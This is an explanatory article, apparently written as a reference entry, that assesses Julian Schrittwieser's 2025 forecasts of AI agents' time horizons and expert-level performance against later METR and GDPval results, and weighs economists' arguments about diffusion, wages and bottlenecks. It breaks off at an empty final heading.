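# Julian Schrittwieser's public statements on AI's economic impact and the automation of work

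## What Schrittwieser has said about AI, work and the economy

Julian Schrittwieser is an AI researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He joined in October 2024 after ten years at Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at Go. He was also lead author on MuZero, which mastered Go, chess and video games without being told their rules. In September 2025 he published a short essay on his blog forecasting how far AI models would get by the end of 2027, and in October he expanded on it in a podcast interview. Most of his public statements about AI's effect on work come from that essay and interview.

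His forecasts concern AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. One measure of an agent's ability is its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours finishes about half of the tasks that take a professional two hours, however long the model itself takes. METR, a research organisation, measures time horizons, mainly on software tasks, and estimates their doubling time, the number of months in which the horizon of the best models doubles. OpenAI's test GDPval covers a wider range of work, with tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. Time horizons and GDPval both measure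 capability rather than diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability to routine use across the economy. Much of the disagreement about Schrittwieser's forecast is about diffusion.

### The essay of September 2025

Schrittwieser published "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" on 27 September 2025. Introducing it on X, he wrote that, as a researcher at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models), he was "often surprised by how unaware of current AI progress public discussions are". He described the essay as a summary of existing studies, with an outlook for the next one to two years. The essay therefore relies on published measurements rather than private knowledge from inside Anthropic.

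He opens with the first weeks of Covid-19. A hundred cases that double every week become 1,600 in four weeks and more than 100,000 in ten, yet the daily news looks unalarming for most of that time. Politicians and journalists kept treating the pandemic as a remote or local problem after the trend had made its scale plain. Schrittwieser thinks people who call AI a "bubble" are making the same mistake of judging today's level and ignoring the rate of change. They watch a model write a program, see it go wrong, and conclude it will never do the job as well as a person. Or they chat with two successive models, notice little difference, and decide progress has stalled.

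As a description of how people misjudge growth, this is convincing. As evidence about AI it is weaker. Epidemiologists knew why Covid cases doubled: each infected person infected several others. Nothing that simple drives the time horizon of AI models, which has grown because companies kept spending more on computing power, data and research, and kept finding better methods. The growth is a regularity in the data, and it could change if any of those inputs did. (Covid curves bent too, once people changed their behaviour.)

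Schrittwieser says he forecasts by extending straight lines on a graph, which he thinks predicts the future better than most experts do. *AI’s Exponential Rise Defies Bubble Narrative*, a Learning Library video about the essay and the interview, supports him with the example of solar power, where forecasters underestimated new installations year after year. But other trends have ended. Airliners got faster for decades until the 1960s and then stopped, largely because flying faster used too much fuel. Extending a trend is a good default, but it gives little indication of when a cost or a physical limit will start to matter.

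The lines he extends come from METR, which had found a doubling time of about seven months, and from GDPval. He brings in GDPval to answer an obvious objection: software is the work that AI engineers know best, so progress there might not carry over to other occupations. From the two trends he draws three dated forecasts:

- By mid-2026, models will be able to work autonomously for a full day, meaning eight working hours.
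- Before the end of 2026, at least one model will match human experts across many industries.
- By the end of 2027, models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

All three are about what models can do. He makes the economic claim in the sentence introducing them, where he writes that 2026 will be a pivotal year for the "widespread integration" of AI into the economy. He gives no figures for this claim, such as the share of firms or workers using AI, the effect on output, or the number of jobs gained or lost.

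That matters because different measures of integration can easily give different results. Most firms in a country might use AI every week while output per hour barely changes, or a few firms might hand whole departments' work to agents while the average firm does nothing. Readers could disagree about whether either outcome counts as widespread integration. The least supported step in the essay is the one from capability to integration, which Schrittwieser makes in a single sentence without evidence. METR and GDPval test models on tasks that somebody has already selected and specified. They don't cover how a firm decides whether to buy the model, whom to make responsible for its errors, or what to do with the time it saves.

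### The interview of October 2025

A month later, Schrittwieser said on the MAD Podcast, hosted by the venture investor Matt Turck, that talk of an AI bubble seemed "very divorced from what was happening in frontier labs". He added, "We are not seeing any slowdown of progress." The strategy consultancy Global Advisors quotes both remarks on its page *Quote*.

People who call AI a bubble may mean that the technology has stopped improving or that investors have paid too much. Schrittwieser's answer deals only with the first worry. As a researcher inside a lab, he is well placed to address it, though he also works for a company that sells the technology. Steady technical progress does not settle whether investors have paid too much. Shareholders in British railways lost fortunes in the 1840s on lines that went on carrying passengers for a century.

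Schrittwieser also said that "every three to four months" a model can do "a task that is twice as long as before completely on its own", as quoted by Global Advisors. This is much faster than the seven-month doubling time in METR's study, at which the time horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year. It grows eightfold if it doubles every four months, and sixteenfold if it doubles every three. He may have meant only that recent models had been running ahead of METR's long-term trend. If he was thinking of models that Anthropic had not yet released, outsiders could not check the figure in October 2025.

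Schrittwieser expects AI capability to rise smoothly, without a sudden break. Agents would take over longer tasks by degrees, which could give workers and governments some warning, but the change could still be fast. If the length of task agents can complete doubles every four months, it goes from one hour to a 40-hour working week in about 21 months. Employment could also change abruptly even if capability rises smoothly. A firm that cannot trust an agent with a whole assignment may keep all its staff, then reorganise all at once when the agent becomes reliable enough.

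He sounded optimistic about jobs themselves. He described people and AI as complements, spoke of tenfold productivity in knowledge work, and said that policy would have to spread the gains.

The commentator in the Learning Library video has since attached a date to the tenfold figure, claiming that Schrittwieser says the data show "18 months until 10x productivity". That line appears in neither the essay nor the podcast's show notes. Eighteen months from October 2025 is April 2027, which matches none of his three forecasts. The commentator also changes the forecast for the end of 2026 from at least one model matching experts to AI in general matching them. The safest reading is that Schrittwieser considers tenfold productivity achievable but has not given a date for it.

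Even with a date, it would not forecast employment, because employment depends on how demand responds to lower prices, and that differs from one kind of work to another. Suppose translators become ten times as productive and the price of translation falls. If customers then want ten times as much translation, the profession stays the same size, but if they want four times as much, only 40% of the hours remain.

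### Comparative advantage in numbers

Schrittwieser bases his optimism about jobs on comparative advantage, which economists have used since David Ricardo in 1817 to explain why countries trade. Even if AI is better at everything, people can gain by specialising in the work where their relative disadvantage is smallest.

An imaginary law office has one employee and one AI agent, each available for eight hours a day. In an hour, the agent can draft ten contracts or settle two client disputes, while the employee can draft one contract or settle one dispute. The agent is better at both, but each dispute it settles takes half an hour, in which it could have drafted five contracts. When the employee settles a dispute, the office loses only one contract.

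Suppose the office has eight disputes a day to settle. If the agent handles them, it spends four hours on disputes and four on drafting, which yields 40 contracts. The employee drafts eight more, for a total of 48. If the employee handles the disputes instead, the agent drafts all day and produces 80 contracts, 32 more than before. The office therefore has a good reason to keep the employee, even though the agent would do the employee's job twice as fast.

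So far this supports Schrittwieser, but it leaves the wage open. Suppose the office can rent unlimited agents at $40 an hour. An agent settles a dispute in half an hour, for $20, so no office will pay a person more than $20 for the hour it takes them. A contract now costs $4 to produce, so a person who drafts contracts earns $4 an hour. Pay will be between $4 and $20. If there are more job-seekers than disputes, the rest must draft contracts, and by offering to settle disputes for less they pull everyone's pay towards $4.

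If the rental price of an agent falls to $4 an hour, the most an office will pay for an hour of the person's work drops from $20 to $2. Comparative advantage is unchanged, because the agent still gives up five contracts per dispute and the person still gives up one. Whether the pay cut is a disaster depends on what the person wants to buy. Contracts have also become ten times cheaper, so $2 buys five of them, as $20 did before. But rent and food will not have fallen as much unless AI has made housing and farming equally cheap. Comparative advantage implies that there is useful work for people to do, but not that they can live on the pay.

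David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts on practical grounds that the argument holds once transaction costs are included, meaning the expense of hiring, supervising and relying on someone. Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4*, the notes to a podcast episode with him, summarises his view that it is already easy to be unemployable and that, for anything important, employers will prefer a reliable machine to a human "who might have a stroke". Suppose transaction costs come to $6 for every hour the law office's employee works. While agents cost $40 an hour, the employee's hour is worth $20 to the office, which leaves at most $14 for the wage. Once agents cost $4, the employee's hour is worth $2 and costs $6 before any pay, so the office would not take the employee on even for free.

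Duvenaud's point is stronger for the long run than for the years Schrittwieser's forecasts cover. As long as agents fail on a large share of long assignments, someone needs to check their work, so reliability is a reason to employ people. No one knows how long that will last, but it would end sooner if the trend Schrittwieser extends continues.

The economist Tyler Cowen shares Schrittwieser's view of employment but expects slower change. In *human life in a post agi world talk*, Cowen also appeals to comparative advantage. He rejects the prediction of mass unemployment, expects many jobs to still require humans, and thinks total leisure time will rise. But he says that incorporating strong AI is "not just a year or two", though it should take less than 40 years. One can therefore accept what Schrittwieser says about complements and still doubt that 2026 would be the pivotal year.

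The wage arithmetic also shows why his remark about policy is important, though brief. If people keep their jobs while the price of AI labour lowers what employers will pay them, most of the gain goes to whoever owns the models, the chips and the land, or to consumers as lower prices. Spreading the gain would take taxes, transfers or wider ownership as well as full employment, and comparative advantage gives no basis for choosing among them.

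### Statements since the interview

Schrittwieser has added little on these subjects. He announced the podcast on X, and in November 2025 he shared the paper on AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems and was his last project at DeepMind. He also welcomed Claude for Life Sciences, Anthropic's tools for biomedical researchers, and wrote that speeding up science is "what excites me so much about AI". He does not revise a forecast or return to the question of jobs in any of the posts on his profile as of June 2026.

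## The forecasts of full-day and expert-level work, and how they turned out

As of December 2026, the date of Schrittwieser's first forecast has passed, the second forecast has a few weeks left, and the third has a year. Whether each proves correct depends a good deal on how METR and OpenAI calculate their numbers, because "work autonomously for a full day" can mean several quite different things.

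### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One of the longer ones, which takes eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. AI agents then tried the same tasks, about eight times each, and METR counted every run as a success or a failure.

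Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the decline. In a slightly rearranged form, the chance *p* that an agent completes a task is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a fivefold gap. It would complete 80% of tasks lasting about an hour and a half, but only 36% of those lasting 16 hours.

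A model with a 50% success rate can still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks the model handled reliably could do much better than 50%.

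### Redoing the extrapolation

GPT-5 was the best model METR had measured in August 2025, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take about two more doublings. That would happen in October 2026 at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, or in April 2026 at a doubling time of four months. By choosing mid-2026, Schrittwieser assumed somewhat faster progress than the long-run trend.

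He had grounds for that. A month before the essay, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. The table applies these rates to GPT-5's exact figure and to its 80% horizon, which is 25 minutes according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches 8 hours | 80% horizon reaches 8 hours |
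|---|---|---|
| 210 days (long run) | August 2026 | January 2028 |
| 185 days (2024) | July 2026 | October 2027 |
| 135 days (2025) | April 2026 | March 2027 |

The 2024 rate gives an eight-hour horizon at 50% success almost exactly when Schrittwieser forecast it, in mid-2026. But none of the three rates gives an eight-hour horizon at 80% success before 2027. To reach that by mid-2026, the horizon would have had to double every two and a half months. His forecast therefore follows from METR's data only if a model that succeeds about half the time counts as able to do a day's work.

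There was also reason to doubt the exponential trend itself. METR found that an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It reasonably did not fit a logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then flattens, because it had seen no slowing. But the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so the data could not rule one out.

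METR's scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated how hard each task was for AI separately from how long it took a person. Difficulty barely rises with length for tasks between two and 30 minutes long. A small gain in ability could therefore greatly increase a model's time horizon in that range, and going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models passed through the easier range in the years before Schrittwieser wrote, which should have made his extrapolation too optimistic.

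### Full-day work by mid-2026

Measured at 50% success, the forecast of full-day work came true four months early. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, uses that figure as its example. In February 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on 3 March, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* now lists the model at about 12 hours.

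The error range on that February figure ran from 6 to 98 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. When an agent completes nearly every task in the set, the task length at which it would fail half the time is beyond most of the data, so the estimate depends on a few long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set, introduced in January, as "nearly saturated". *The Customer Is the Builder*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, follows METR's practice and leaves models with estimates above 16 hours out of its trend line.

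The range for Opus 4.6 begins below eight hours, so that model alone would not settle whether the full-day forecast came true. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

Errors in the human times could still affect this result. People's times are missing or unusable for 29% of the tasks Nguyen and Fithian examined, and METR used expert values instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If METR's times were too long by that factor, a model would need a measured horizon of about 18 hours to have a true horizon of eight, and Mythos is at least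 close to that. Counting the people who tried a task and failed instead raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The conclusion that models reached an eight-hour horizon at 50% success by mid-2026 therefore looks fairly safe, though the exact month is uncertain.

The forecast failed at an 80% success rate. Reports in mid-2026 put Mythos's 80% horizon at three to four hours, or half a working day, roughly as expected from the usual gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. The 80% horizon matters more to an employer, who would not normally say someone can do a job if they fail at it half the time.

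*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a 2025 paper on METR's data, explores a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute that the task would take a human. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's measured gap between the two is wider, probably in part because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, so an agent can fail at some short tasks even if it is reliable on others.

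Someone could also take "work for a full day" literally, as running for eight hours without supervision. In that sense, the forecast was true almost as soon as Schrittwieser made it. Two days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it had seen the model keep working for more than 30 hours on complex tasks. METR put the same model's time horizon at around two hours, but time horizon has little to do with how long an agent can run. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may need only an hour or two. An agent may also keep running for hours after it has gone wrong.

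### A day's work for whom?

METR bases its human times on people who are new to the project. It compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's ordinary work. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If that ratio held for longer jobs, a contractor's eight-hour task would take a maintainer about 27 to 96 minutes.

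METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that software can usually check. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But agents improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. This supports Schrittwieser's method more than his date, because if messy work follows the same trend from a lower starting point, agents will still become able to do it, but later.

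METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The horizon at a 50% success rate is usually four to six times the horizon at 80%, so a 40-hour horizon at 50% implies one of roughly seven to ten hours at 80%. The more demanding version of the full-day forecast has therefore probably come true on METR-style tasks, a few months late.

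Progress on judgment is much less clear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at test design, though. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

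The gap is even wider on work that companies give their own models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style estimates for the same models. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

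These numbers probably exaggerate the gap. The METR-style estimates are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than measured on METR's tasks. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach the 80% threshold. Still, correcting for this would have to lengthen OpenAI's 12-minute horizon fortyfold to reach a working day. OpenAI also says its models do less well on tasks from its employees than on METR's original set. The forecast is right about specified tasks with checkable results, but no comparable evidence supports it for an ordinary day of office work.

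### Expert-level work by the end of 2026

OpenAI designed GDPval to cover more of the work done in an office. Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each of 44 occupations. A task might require a legal brief, a nursing care plan or an engineering drawing. Graders from the same occupation compare the model's version with an expert's, without knowing which is which, and judge the model's to be better, worse or about as good.

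In OpenAI's first results, from September 2025, graders rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. The figure for GPT-5 was 38.8%. For Schrittwieser's forecast that one model would match experts across many industries to come true, models therefore needed to improve only modestly in 15 months.

It came within three months, when OpenAI reported a GDPval score of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% the following March. OpenAI then gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted in October, so the March score understates what the best models can do now.

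These scores count ties in the model's favour, so a model that merely equalled the experts would score slightly above 50%. If two equally good experts competed and graders called 10% of the comparisons a tie, each would score 55%. A score of 83% is above any plausible threshold for equality.

Two human graders agreed on only about 71% of comparisons, so a difference of a few points between models is hard to interpret. But random disagreement pulls scores towards the middle and cannot easily produce a score of 83%. A preference that graders share is more worrying. OpenAI noticed that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. A grader may prefer the better-looking of two documents and miss an error that a client would find later.

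The larger weakness is that the tasks are self-contained. The model receives a written request and any files it needs, and delivers its work in one go. It doesn't have to find out what the client wants, notice that a file is missing or revise a draft after a colleague objects. In many occupations, those are the parts of the job that take experience. The result strongly supports the claim that models can produce expert-quality documents from a good brief, but provides weak evidence about the work that comes before the brief.

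Tests closer to a real workplace give less favourable results. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on work its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The test covered only research work at one employer, so it can't refute a claim about many industries. It does show that the best models of November 2026 can beat experts in blind comparisons and still fall short of what an employer expects from its staff.

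Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, report that the best model scored 12% on a newer test covering 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, and they criticise tests that select work by its share of GDP. The test was built to be hard for the best models, and experts might also score badly, so the result does not show that models are worse than experts. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took first place despite doing badly at software engineering. That result is more useful for judging Schrittwieser's forecast, which requires a single model to match experts in many fields, because it shows that the best model overall is not necessarily the best in each field.

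This forecast came true about a year early on GDPval, the test he based it on. But if "match human experts" means doing the experts' jobs, the evidence so far is against the forecast.

### The forecast for 2027

Schrittwieser's last forecast is that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027. It is the hardest of his forecasts to get wrong, because it sets no threshold for "frequently" or "many". It is probably already true of self-contained tasks like those in GDPval, so it is a substantive prediction only for work that depends on judgment or on knowing an organisation from the inside.

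The overall pace favours Schrittwieser's forecasts. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January figures, calculated the same rate but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures do not yet show one. At this rate, two more doublings would take the horizon from a working week to a working month by about the middle of 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected it to reach a working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

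AI may be speeding up its own development. METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to the research, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and companies can train a model on millions of attempts. A computer can't check a business strategy or a research plan in the same way, and the outcome may take years to appear. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so there may still be no measurement that settles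 the forecast at the end of 2027.

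## Why many economists expect slower change

An economist can accept all of Schrittwieser's forecasts about capability and still doubt that 2026 would be a pivotal year for the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of five groups, including academic economists and AI company staff, on how AI would affect the US economy. The 69 economists answered between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name. On average, they gave a 61% chance to "moderate or rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI starts to independently do tasks that take skilled people days. Yet their median forecast for economic growth through 2030, reported in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, was 2.5% a year, barely above recent rates.

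On METR's tasks, models had already reached that level by November 2026. These economists mostly expect the delay to come after the technology works, while it is being integrated.

### Reorganising comes first

The usual historical comparison is with electric motors. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that American factories still got less than 5% of their mechanical power from electric motors in 1900, about two decades after the first power stations opened. Productivity began to grow quickly only in the 1920s. Early adopters had replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up cheaper single-storey buildings.

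Economists call this kind of spending complementary investment. It covers the data, training and reorganisation a firm needs before it can benefit from a new technology. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in "The Productivity J-Curve" that such investment can make measured productivity fall before it rises. Suppose a firm of 100 people moves five of them onto cleaning up its data and rewriting its procedures for AI agents. It now sells 5% less with the same staff, so its measured productivity drops by 5%. The cleaned-up data and new procedures are valuable, but national accounts mostly leave them out. If the five later return to their old work and everyone has become 10% more productive, measured productivity jumps.

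Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a colleague of Schrittwieser, accepts that time horizons are growing rapidly but still expects economic effects to lag. At a Harvard event in September 2026, he said that models need context as well as capability, and that large companies keep much of that context behind internal data barriers. AI may not do much for these companies until they invest in reorganising that context, according to 赵's Chinese account of the event, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*.

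The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for weak productivity figures, but it is hard to disprove. Productivity also falls when a firm wastes money on a useless technology, and for the first few years the two cases look alike in the statistics. The theory doesn't specify when the recovery must begin.

### Rules, responsibility and trust

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the slower adaptation of people, organisations and laws. A better model directly speeds up only the first of these.

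They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals. It had looked accurate in development, but in use it missed about two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already spotted the infection. Hospitals have good reason to test such a tool on their own patients before relying on it, and this is slow because they have to wait for patients to fall ill.

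Liability slows change even where the model is good. A lawyer who files a brief is responsible for it in court no matter who drafted it, so a careful lawyer will read the brief and check the cases it cites. If checking takes three hours and drafting used to take five, a model that drafts instantly cuts the job from eight hours to three. To save the last three, the lawyer needs a reason to stop checking, such as a long record of reliability or an insurer willing to cover the errors.

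This argument is strongest for medicine, law and other regulated work, and weaker for software and marketing, where mistakes are often easy to undo. It also matters less if new firms can organise themselves around agents from the start and take customers from older ones, because the economy can then change faster than the typical company does.

### What one bottleneck does to the total

The lawyer's checking is a bottleneck, an unautomated part of production that limits the gain from automating the rest. Suppose a job takes 40 hours a week and AI makes half of the work ten times faster. That half then takes two hours instead of 20, so the whole job takes 22 hours. Output per hour rises by a factor of 40/22, or about 1.8. Even if that half took no time, the factor would only be two.

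More generally, if a share *ρ* of the hours stays the same and AI does the rest *λ* times as fast, output per hour rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/\lambda}$$

This is a simplified form of a model by the economist Benjamin Jones. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, explains it in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*. The table gives the results for a few cases.

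| Share of hours unchanged | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 3% | 7.9 | 25 | 33 |

Schrittwieser's tenfold productivity gain would be hard to reach by this measure. Even if AI did its part 100 times as fast as a person, the work left to people could take up only about 9% of the original hours. In a 40-hour week, that is about three and a half hours for all the meetings, checks and decisions that still need a person.

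Similar limits apply to whole industries. Barak puts software at about 2% of the economy, so automating all of it would raise GDP by only about 2%. He estimates that cognitive work makes up at least 30%, and automating that much would raise GDP by about 42%, or roughly 3.5% a year if it took a decade.

As AI makes some things cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on everything else. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy that produces only opinion articles and buildings. If writing becomes 100 times faster and construction doesn't change, the economy might only double in size, because articles can't replace buildings. Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach an even more cautious result in a paper on such "weak links". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, summarises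 their figures as output about 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

The formula probably understates how much automation can change individual jobs. It assumes that a firm needs the automated and unautomated parts in fixed proportions, but a firm can hold fewer meetings if drafting is cheap and meetings are expensive. The share of work that isn't automated will also shrink as models improve.

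Even if bottlenecks limit the total gain, it could still arrive quickly. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* adds several obstacles to a growth model, including workers who can't move to new tasks, and still gets world growth of 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. With the other 60% unchanged, the simple formula allows a gain of at most 67%, which is also about 12% a year if spread over four and a half years. Bottlenecks therefore rule out explosive growth only if automation is slow or stops well short of the whole economy.

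Growth could also last longer if AI speeds up invention. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts technologies that do this with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated. But research has its own bottlenecks. Even if AI can design a drug in an afternoon, testing it may still require a trial that follows patients for five years.

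### Moll's explanation of the insiders

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas think people inside AI companies overlook these obstacles because of where they work. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), they accept that AI capabilities are already exploding, but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Annual growth of 4.7% would double the economy in 15 years, while 16.6% would multiply it by ten.

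They agree that standard growth theory permits the higher figure. If machines can replace workers, an economy can build more machines without running short of people to operate them. But reaching that figure requires five conditions to hold together: automation must spread quickly across the economy, people must keep spending heavily on what it makes cheap, someone must be able to buy the extra output, AI must not cause destructive cyber incidents, and AI must automate research.

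They mainly attribute the higher forecasts to insiders extrapolating from their surroundings. A researcher who sees agents write most of a lab's code may expect the same to happen soon in accounting and construction. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that Moll compares this with Germany's gas crisis of 2022. Industry leaders warned that losing Russian gas would devastate the German economy, while Moll and eight other economists calculated that an embargo would cost between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. Germany lost most of its Russian gas that year and had only a mild downturn.

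The comparison supports Moll's point about insiders, but it also counts against the bottleneck argument. The industrialists had overestimated a bottleneck, and German companies coped by finding other fuels, importing products they had been making with gas, and using less gas. Economists who treat today's unautomated tasks as fixed could be making the same mistake.

It is also unclear how far the criticism applies to Schrittwieser, because he looked beyond software, at GDPval, and has not forecast double-digit growth. It applies better to his expectation of widespread integration of AI in 2026, because a lab that builds agents has the staff, data and motive to integrate them before anyone else.

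### The case for faster diffusion

Schrittwieser doesn't answer any of these objections in his essay, but other people have. One reply is that a factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and often put up a new building, whereas an office can use an AI agent on the computers it already has. Narayanan and Kapoor note that access to generative AI costs much less than a personal computer did, though they use this to explain why early adoption figures look so impressive. The reply about equipment is sound, but companies still have to organize their data and decide who is responsible for what.

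Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in December 2025 that agents could do much of that work too. He said a humanlike AI worker would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read a company's files and messages within minutes. He concluded that slow diffusion was a sign that AI still lacked necessary capabilities. If so, adoption should speed up sharply as agents improve. His argument works well for cleaning up data or connecting old software, but less well for getting permission to read the files or a regulator's approval, because an agent can request these but can't grant them.

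In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against expecting explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found none of them decisive. But they also thought high confidence in such growth was unwarranted.

Barak makes the most direct attempt to estimate economic effects from time horizons. He assumes that the share of an industry's tasks that take a person longer than some time *T* is proportional to 1/*T*, so the share that AI cannot do halves each time its time horizon doubles. If the horizon doubles every six months, an industry would go from half automated to 97% automated in two years.

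Barak calls the assumption "not really justified" and "extremely aggressive", since it ignores diffusion. It also looks doubtful given METR's results. The longest time horizons grew roughly eightfold between November 2025 and November 2026, so Barak's assumption would imply that seven-eighths of the tasks previously beyond AI came within its reach in that year. This is hard to reconcile with the much shorter horizons Naam reports for AI companies' internal work.

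He also considers a much slower scenario, in which AI automates about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Productivity growth would then reach the scale of the Industrial Revolution within one to two decades. This is the more useful of his results because it doesn't require firms to change their behavior suddenly. It does assume that a steady fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year, and Barak notes that automation has advanced more slowly than that for the past 80 years, roughly linearly.

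### Anthropic's own range

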